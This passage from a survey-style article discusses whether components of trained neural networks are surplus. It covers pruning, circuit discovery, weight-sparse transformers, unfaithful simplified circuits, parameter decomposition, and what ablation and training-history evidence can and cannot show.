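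Under the original training settings, 9 of 16 runs succeeded with this operation and 3 of 16 without it. Aquino-Michaels then phased it out once a run passed 80 percent accuracy by gradually blending the modified read back into the ordinary one. In the hardest setting, 7 of 8 runs succeeded, and all seven finished as ordinary networks with at least 97.6 percent accuracy.

Twelve trained networks that had failed completely stayed at chance when the operation was added afterwards. A simple decoder could recover about half of the stored pairs from networks like these, so their memories did contain information. But the networks had never learned to read it, and a better-balanced matrix couldn't replace that learning.

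But much of the original advantage came from the learning-rate schedule. When the learning rate fell more slowly, the ordinary network succeeded in 11 of 16 runs instead of 3 after the same number of steps. The extra operation also makes each step take about six times as long. Given equal computing time and a constant learning rate, the ordinary network succeeded in 14 of 16 runs and the modified one in 13. The operation may still be worthwhile in the hardest setting, where an ordinary network succeeded in only 1 of 4 runs, but nobody has compared the two there with equal computing time. These results all come from one artificial task and a 78,000-parameter network.

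### Removed is not the same as idle

The removal test and the from-scratch test give different answers for these components:

| Component | Removing it after training | Training without it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra linear layer | Exact, with no retraining | Works, sometimes more slowly |
| LayerNorm | Ruins the model at once, but costs little with gradual retraining | Works in toy models, untested here at GPT-2's size |
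| Positional embeddings | Costs almost nothing after retraining | Works, with 9 percent higher perplexity |
| Extra memory operation | Costs 5 to 9 points at once, almost nothing if gradual | Fails more often, depending heavily on the learning rate |

Only the linear layers pass the strict removal test. When the other components are removed, retraining can shift their work to the remaining weights, as it can after pruning. A transformer whose positional embeddings have been removed still needs information about word order, which it has to get from the limits on which tokens each token can attend to. GPT-2 without LayerNorm compensates in part by keeping its token vectors more similar in size.

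A small loss after retraining therefore shows that a network can work without a component, but not that the original network did not use it. Baroni and colleagues suggest using their modified models as stand-ins for the original GPT-2, but they advise caution because the models are similar internally but not identical.

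## What does this mean for interpreting trained models?

If most of a trained network's weights are surplus, deleting them might expose the network's algorithm. *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019) hypothesizes that unnecessary parameters only obscure a simpler function. It also considers the opposite possibility, that a smaller network has to squeeze its concepts together and becomes harder to interpret.

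Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, argues in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) that researchers who examine only the finished network can mistake leftovers of training for working parts. Some leftovers may be like the human tailbone, which lost its original function, while others may be side effects that never had one. She therefore wants researchers to repeat their analyses on checkpoints from several stages of training.

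Both views imply that a finished network contains parts that contribute little to its answers. They differ on whether testing the finished network is enough to identify and explain those parts. Saphra accepts that researchers can make some simple claims without studying the network's training history, such as the claim that a neuron is active when a certain property is present. She also says that researchers can't establish causes by watching a network train unless they intervene.

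### Neurons that matter only at the start of training

Image classifiers, for example, often contain neurons that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra says that networks do better if researchers prevent these neurons from developing, even though it's natural to assume that the networks need them.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found something more complicated. They measured how selective each neuron was with the index

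(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

where μ₁ is the neuron's average response to its favourite class and μ₂ is its average response to all the others. A neuron with averages of 3 and 1 scores 0.5, and one that responds to only one class scores 1.

In ResNet-50 on ImageNet, selectivity in the early and middle layers rose sharply during the first pass through the data and then fell over the next few. In the finished network, switching off the most selective neurons in these layers did less harm than switching off random ones. (In the last group of layers, selective neurons stayed important throughout.)

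The researchers then penalized selectivity in the early and middle layers. When the penalty applied from the start, the final network was clearly less accurate. When it began after the first pass or later, the network did almost as well as one without the penalty. Selectivity therefore helped with learning but contributed little to the finished network.

The neurons stayed in the network and could serve other functions, so this is not the same as having surplus parameters. The early help also wasn't essential, because the network recovered if the penalty was switched off after the first few passes, although recovery took more than 20 further passes.

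The strength of the penalty may explain the conflict with Saphra's account. A penalty one twentieth as strong made little difference even when applied from the start of training, and the earlier experiments that sometimes found an improvement used weaker penalties and smaller networks. Saphra's broader point still holds, because nobody could have told from the finished network alone whether these neurons had helped or hindered training.

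### How pruning finds circuits

Pruning for compression tries to preserve everything a network can do. To find a circuit, researchers prune for one narrow behaviour at a time, so they can usually remove far more. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, treat the search as an optimization problem over edges, the connections between components. Other methods choose among nodes, such as single neurons. A typical search over nodes has four steps:

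1. Collect examples of the behaviour, such as unfinished lines of code and their correct continuations.
2. Freeze the network's weights and apply a mask to its nodes instead of its weights.
3. Replace the activity of each removed node with its average over ordinary text. This is called mean ablation.
4. Adjust the mask to minimize (loss on the task) + λ × (number of nodes kept), where a larger λ favours a smaller circuit.

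Two tests can then check the circuit. A sufficiency test ablates everything outside it and measures whether the behaviour survives. A necessity test ablates only the circuit and measures whether the behaviour fails. The search already selects for circuits that are sufficient, so passing the necessity test is more informative.

### Training language models with sparse weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made networks sparse during training instead of afterwards. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

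Even these models had extra parameters while they learned. Gao and colleagues began training with all the weights and gradually reduced their number over the first half of the run, because they found that this helped substantially.

They then wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close quoted text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a given loss. On average, the circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

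The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, whether single or double, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

Understanding a circuit can also help predict a model's mistakes. Another circuit determines whether to close one list or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. If each opening bracket counts as 1 and everything else as 0, two brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05. The circuit should therefore close too few brackets when the list is long. The complete sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

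The circuits also passed the necessity test. Ablating only their few nodes severely damaged performance on the tasks.

The sixteenfold difference arises partly because Gao and colleagues counted edges. If ten nodes in one layer of a dense network feed ten in the next, they have 100 edges between them, while the same 20 nodes in a sparse network might have 15. A circuit with fewer edges is easier to follow, but it doesn't necessarily involve fewer nodes.

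Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, and at a fixed size, a sparser model predicts code less well. Making sparse models larger improves this trade-off, but it remains difficult to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues don't expect to train state-of-the-art models this way.

They therefore also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its internal activity into the dense model's and back at every layer. In one test, they gave both models code with a double quotation mark and changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark. Passing this change through a bridge sharply raised the probability that the dense model would choose a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code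 should end in a colon, worked less well. The bridges could help researchers study dense models, but two successful changes don't show that the sparse and dense models use the same algorithms throughout.

### Can a single weight have a meaning?

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether it is possible to describe briefly when a particular weight matters. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a simple rule describing those places. For example, one weight in Gao and colleagues' model mattered at the words "import" and "from".

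To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. If removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010, and keeping it only where the rule applies reduces that rise to 0.0001, the rule accounts for 90 percent of the effect. They also tried keeping the weight only where the rule did *not* apply, which should reduce the rise very little. A rule passed if keeping the weight where the rule applied eliminated at least 75 percent of the rise, keeping it only elsewhere eliminated at most 25 percent, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

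| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights in the layers of neurons between the attention layers. The abstract gives 12 to 31 percent for sparse models, which doesn't match these detailed results. The two models trained on simple stories are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text.

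The last column is the most trustworthy, since many rules for dense weights worked on one sample of text and failed on another. Removing a dense weight usually has a tiny effect, so a low rate could mean that dense weights are surplus, or that many weights share each function. The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it does, and they can't express conditions such as being inside an open quotation.

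### Does pruning after training make a network more readable?

Frankle and Bau tested their hypothesis by pruning ResNet-50 and counting the neurons that respond to something people have a name for. They counted a neuron as interpretable if the parts of an image where it responded most strongly overlapped with the parts labelled as a particular object, scene, colour or texture by more than 5 percent of their combined area.

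The number of interpretable neurons stayed about the same until pruning had removed 83 percent of the weights, then fell along with accuracy. So as long as the network stayed accurate, deleting weights neither exposed new concepts nor hid old ones. After pruning had removed 89 percent of the weights, nearly 80 percent of the neurons that had been interpretable still were, and about 70 percent of those recognized the same concept as before.

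Frankle and Bau rewound the remaining weights almost to the start of training after each round of pruning, so the network had a chance to learn new concepts. They also removed no neurons, so a method that removes whole neurons could give different results.

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) looked for circuits instead of single neurons. Zhang removed 70 or 90 percent of a vision transformer's weights, retrained it, and extracted a circuit for each of 100 kinds of image. The weights became more modular, meaning they split more cleanly into groups with few strong connections between them, but the circuits did not shrink. They took up 15.0 percent of the nodes in the original network and between 15.6 and 15.9 percent in the pruned ones.

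At 70 percent sparsity, the pruned circuits contained about a third as many weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network. They used at least as large a share of the surviving weights as they had used of all the weights before pruning. Zhang also retrained an unpruned network, and its circuits grew slightly too, so retraining accounts for some of the increase in share.

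In a separate test, Zhang removed 70 percent of the weights without retraining and then restored some of them. Summed over all classes, restoring the deleted weights in a class's original circuit undid 93 percent of the damage to that class, while restoring the same number elsewhere undid at most 42 percent. Removing the weights cut accuracy on American alligators from 92 to 48 percent, and restoring those in the alligator circuit brought it back to 92. Weights that a pruning method ranks as unimportant can therefore still matter for particular images, which fits the uneven losses that Hooker and colleagues found.

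Zhang suggests that a network trained with few weights can organize its computation around them, while pruning a trained network removes weights from a computation it has already learned. This would explain why Gao and colleagues found smaller circuits and Zhang did not. But Gao and colleagues counted edges in small language models, while Zhang counted nodes in image networks. Nobody has tested the explanation by training Zhang's architecture with sparse weights from scratch.

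Ordinary networks may also be easier to interpret than the study of single weights suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that activity in ordinary language models can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features from sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to break that activity into simpler parts.

### When a simplified model gives the right answers for the wrong reasons

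A simplified version of a network can match the original on familiar inputs but behave differently on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed this with transformers trained on balanced brackets and on code. They simplified the networks' internal states, for example by grouping similar states. The simplified versions matched the originals less closely on tests that required systematic generalization.

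Sometimes the original network generalized correctly and the simplified version did not. In other cases the simplified version did better, which is also a failure if the aim is to explain the original, because someone who relied on the simplified version would expect the network to succeed where it fails.

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, looked for similar failures in circuits from weight-sparse models. Drori first confirmed that sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, even when size was measured in nodes, though the advantage was weaker on one of three tasks.

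Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence with a man's name and "when" after one with a woman's name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95 percent accurate. The sensible version of the task, which required "he" or "she", needed only about 10 nodes. The original model had no reason to contain a circuit for the nonsense version, so the mask had helped to create the behaviour, as masks can in random, untrained networks.

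Some nodes also changed roles. One was active for men's names in the complete model and for women's names in the pruned one. In another circuit, an attention head that normally focused on the name spread its attention evenly over the whole sentence. The circuit still worked because it kept only signals that were strong at names, but the complete model found names differently.

LayerNorm can make such circuits look better than they are. Suppose ten nodes each add 1 to the score of the right word, and the full list of numbers has a size of 20. LayerNorm divides by that size, so the total contribution is 10/20, or 0.5. If pruning keeps only two of the ten nodes and shrinks the size to 4, the contribution is 2/4, also 0.5, so the two nodes appear to contribute as much as all ten did.

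Drori prevented this by making the pruned model divide by the same numbers as the complete one, and the circuits became much larger. They generalized better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one. Models without LayerNorm would avoid the rescaling, but their circuits could probably still be misleading in other ways.

These results don't refute sparse training. Drori set removed nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation that Gao and colleagues used. Drori later suggested that mean ablation might have been more faithful, but with mean ablation, even choosing between "he" and "she" took about 100 nodes.

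### More than one circuit, and parts that cover for each other

Pruning can also return different circuits for the same behaviour. Drori used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be a pronoun for the first person named. In the examples used for pruning, one person was always male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's.

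The two rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. The complete model was right in 81 percent of these cases, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random settings, and 77 runs reached the required loss. Many of the resulting circuits got almost every same-gender sentence wrong, while others did well. Someone who ran the pruning only once might have reported the wrong rule with apparently good evidence.

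More than one circuit can also be genuinely present. Suppose a network answers "yes" when its score is above 0.5, and two neurons each add 1 when the answer should be yes and 0 when it should be no:

| Neurons switched off | Score when the answer is yes | Score when the answer is no | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | Always correct |
| First | 1 | 0 | Always correct |
| Second | 1 | 0 | Always correct |
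| Both | 0 | 0 | Always answers "no" |

Either neuron is sufficient without the other. A search for the smallest circuit would return one of them, more or less arbitrarily. Someone who switched the neurons off one at a time would conclude that both were unused, although the network needs at least one of them.

In this example, the second neuron behaves the same when the first is removed. In real networks, the remaining components can also change what they do. When Gupta and colleagues switched off attention heads, other heads made up for the loss. A small effect under ablation may therefore mean that a component does little or that something else replaces it.

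Duplication can also make a component look more important than it is. In the circuit for counting brackets, Gao and colleagues found that two successive attention layers wrote nearly the same signal. Deleting the second layer's contribution raised the model's loss on ordinary code by 0.004, but replacing it with a rescaled copy of the first layer's signal raised the loss by only 0.0007, so the second layer mostly amplified that signal. Merging two copies of a neuron uses the same kind of rescaling. Gao and colleagues warn that rescaling can hide other work that a component does.

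*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites research that followed circuits across training checkpoints and model sizes. The general mechanisms stayed the same, but the components involved kept changing. So a description such as "this neuron detects indirect objects" may be true of one checkpoint but of little use for understanding how such models work.

### Splitting up weights without deleting any

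Parameter decomposition is meant to describe the part of a network that handles a given input, without removing the rest. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced one version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. According to Gao and colleagues, this approach writes the weights as a sum of simple components, with the goal that each output depends on only a few of them. A single weight can belong to several components.

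A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows why that could help. Suppose it computes

y₁ = x₁ + 2x₂

y₂ = 2x₁ + x₂

These four weights are the sum of two components. The first adds 1.5(x₁ + x₂) to both outputs. The second subtracts 0.5(x₁ − x₂) from y₁ and adds the same amount to y₂.

If the two inputs are always equal, the second component always gives zero and the first one describes everything the layer does. But deleting any of the four weights would change the output, so no mask can remove the unused part. The same was true of the earlier networks whose neurons had to be rotated. A decomposition can separate the unused part because its components don't have to line up with individual weights.

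It is hard to tell whether the components found by a learned decomposition are part of the network or artifacts of the method, since the pressure to find simple components could shape the result. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied raw weights partly to avoid this question.

A developer of parameter decomposition raised a related problem in a comment on Drori's post. When researchers choose many nodes to ablate at once, they can end up with important nodes whose effects cancel. For example, ablating either neuron of a cancelling pair alone has an effect, but ablating both has none.

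The developer's group therefore began to ablate randomly chosen subsets of the components that should not matter, as in the stochastic parameter decomposition that Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in 2025. They later searched for the subsets whose ablation would do the most damage, which is a stricter test of whether the remaining components explain the output. The search needs limits, because it can otherwise exploit random noise to make a correct explanation fail.

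### What can an interpreter conclude from an unused part?

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of evidence. Association shows that two things occur together, and an inactive neuron is evidence of this kind. Intervention, such as ablation, shows what happens when someone changes one of them. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened otherwise. The claim that a network would not have learned without some component is counterfactual, so no test on the finished network can establish it.

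Comparing checkpoints can narrow down the explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers use changes during training both to explain how mechanisms form and to choose between competing accounts of what they do. For instance, if a structure produces an ability, the two should appear at about the same time, but they could also appear together by coincidence. Biderman and colleagues cite an experiment that tested for causation by changing when a language model developed an internal representation of grammar. It confirmed that the representation led to the later improvement in grammatical ability.

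The same caution applies to structure that seems left over from an earlier strategy, such as the temporary circuits described above. Each inference about an unused or duplicated part needs its own test:

| What a researcher sees | What it supports | What they might wrongly infer | Test for the stronger claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching a part off changes no answers | The network can give those answers without it | The part does nothing | Switch it off together with similar parts, and try rare and unfamiliar inputs |
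| Two parts carry nearly the same signal | They may be duplicates | Either can go | Remove one, rescale the other, and check a wide range of inputs |
| Removing a part does damage | The network, as it stands, uses the part | No equally small network could do without it | Merge or rescale the remaining parts, or retrain them |
| A small circuit reproduces a behaviour | The circuit is sufficient on those examples | The network works this way | Ablate the circuit, ablate random subsets of the rest, repeat the search, and compare answers on new inputs |
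| A part was active early in training and is now unused | Its role has changed | Training needed it | Suppress it from the start, and compare with suppressing it later |

The last test is usually the hardest to do on a large language model. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies rarely share checkpoints from the middle of training, and that access to more than one training run is even rarer.
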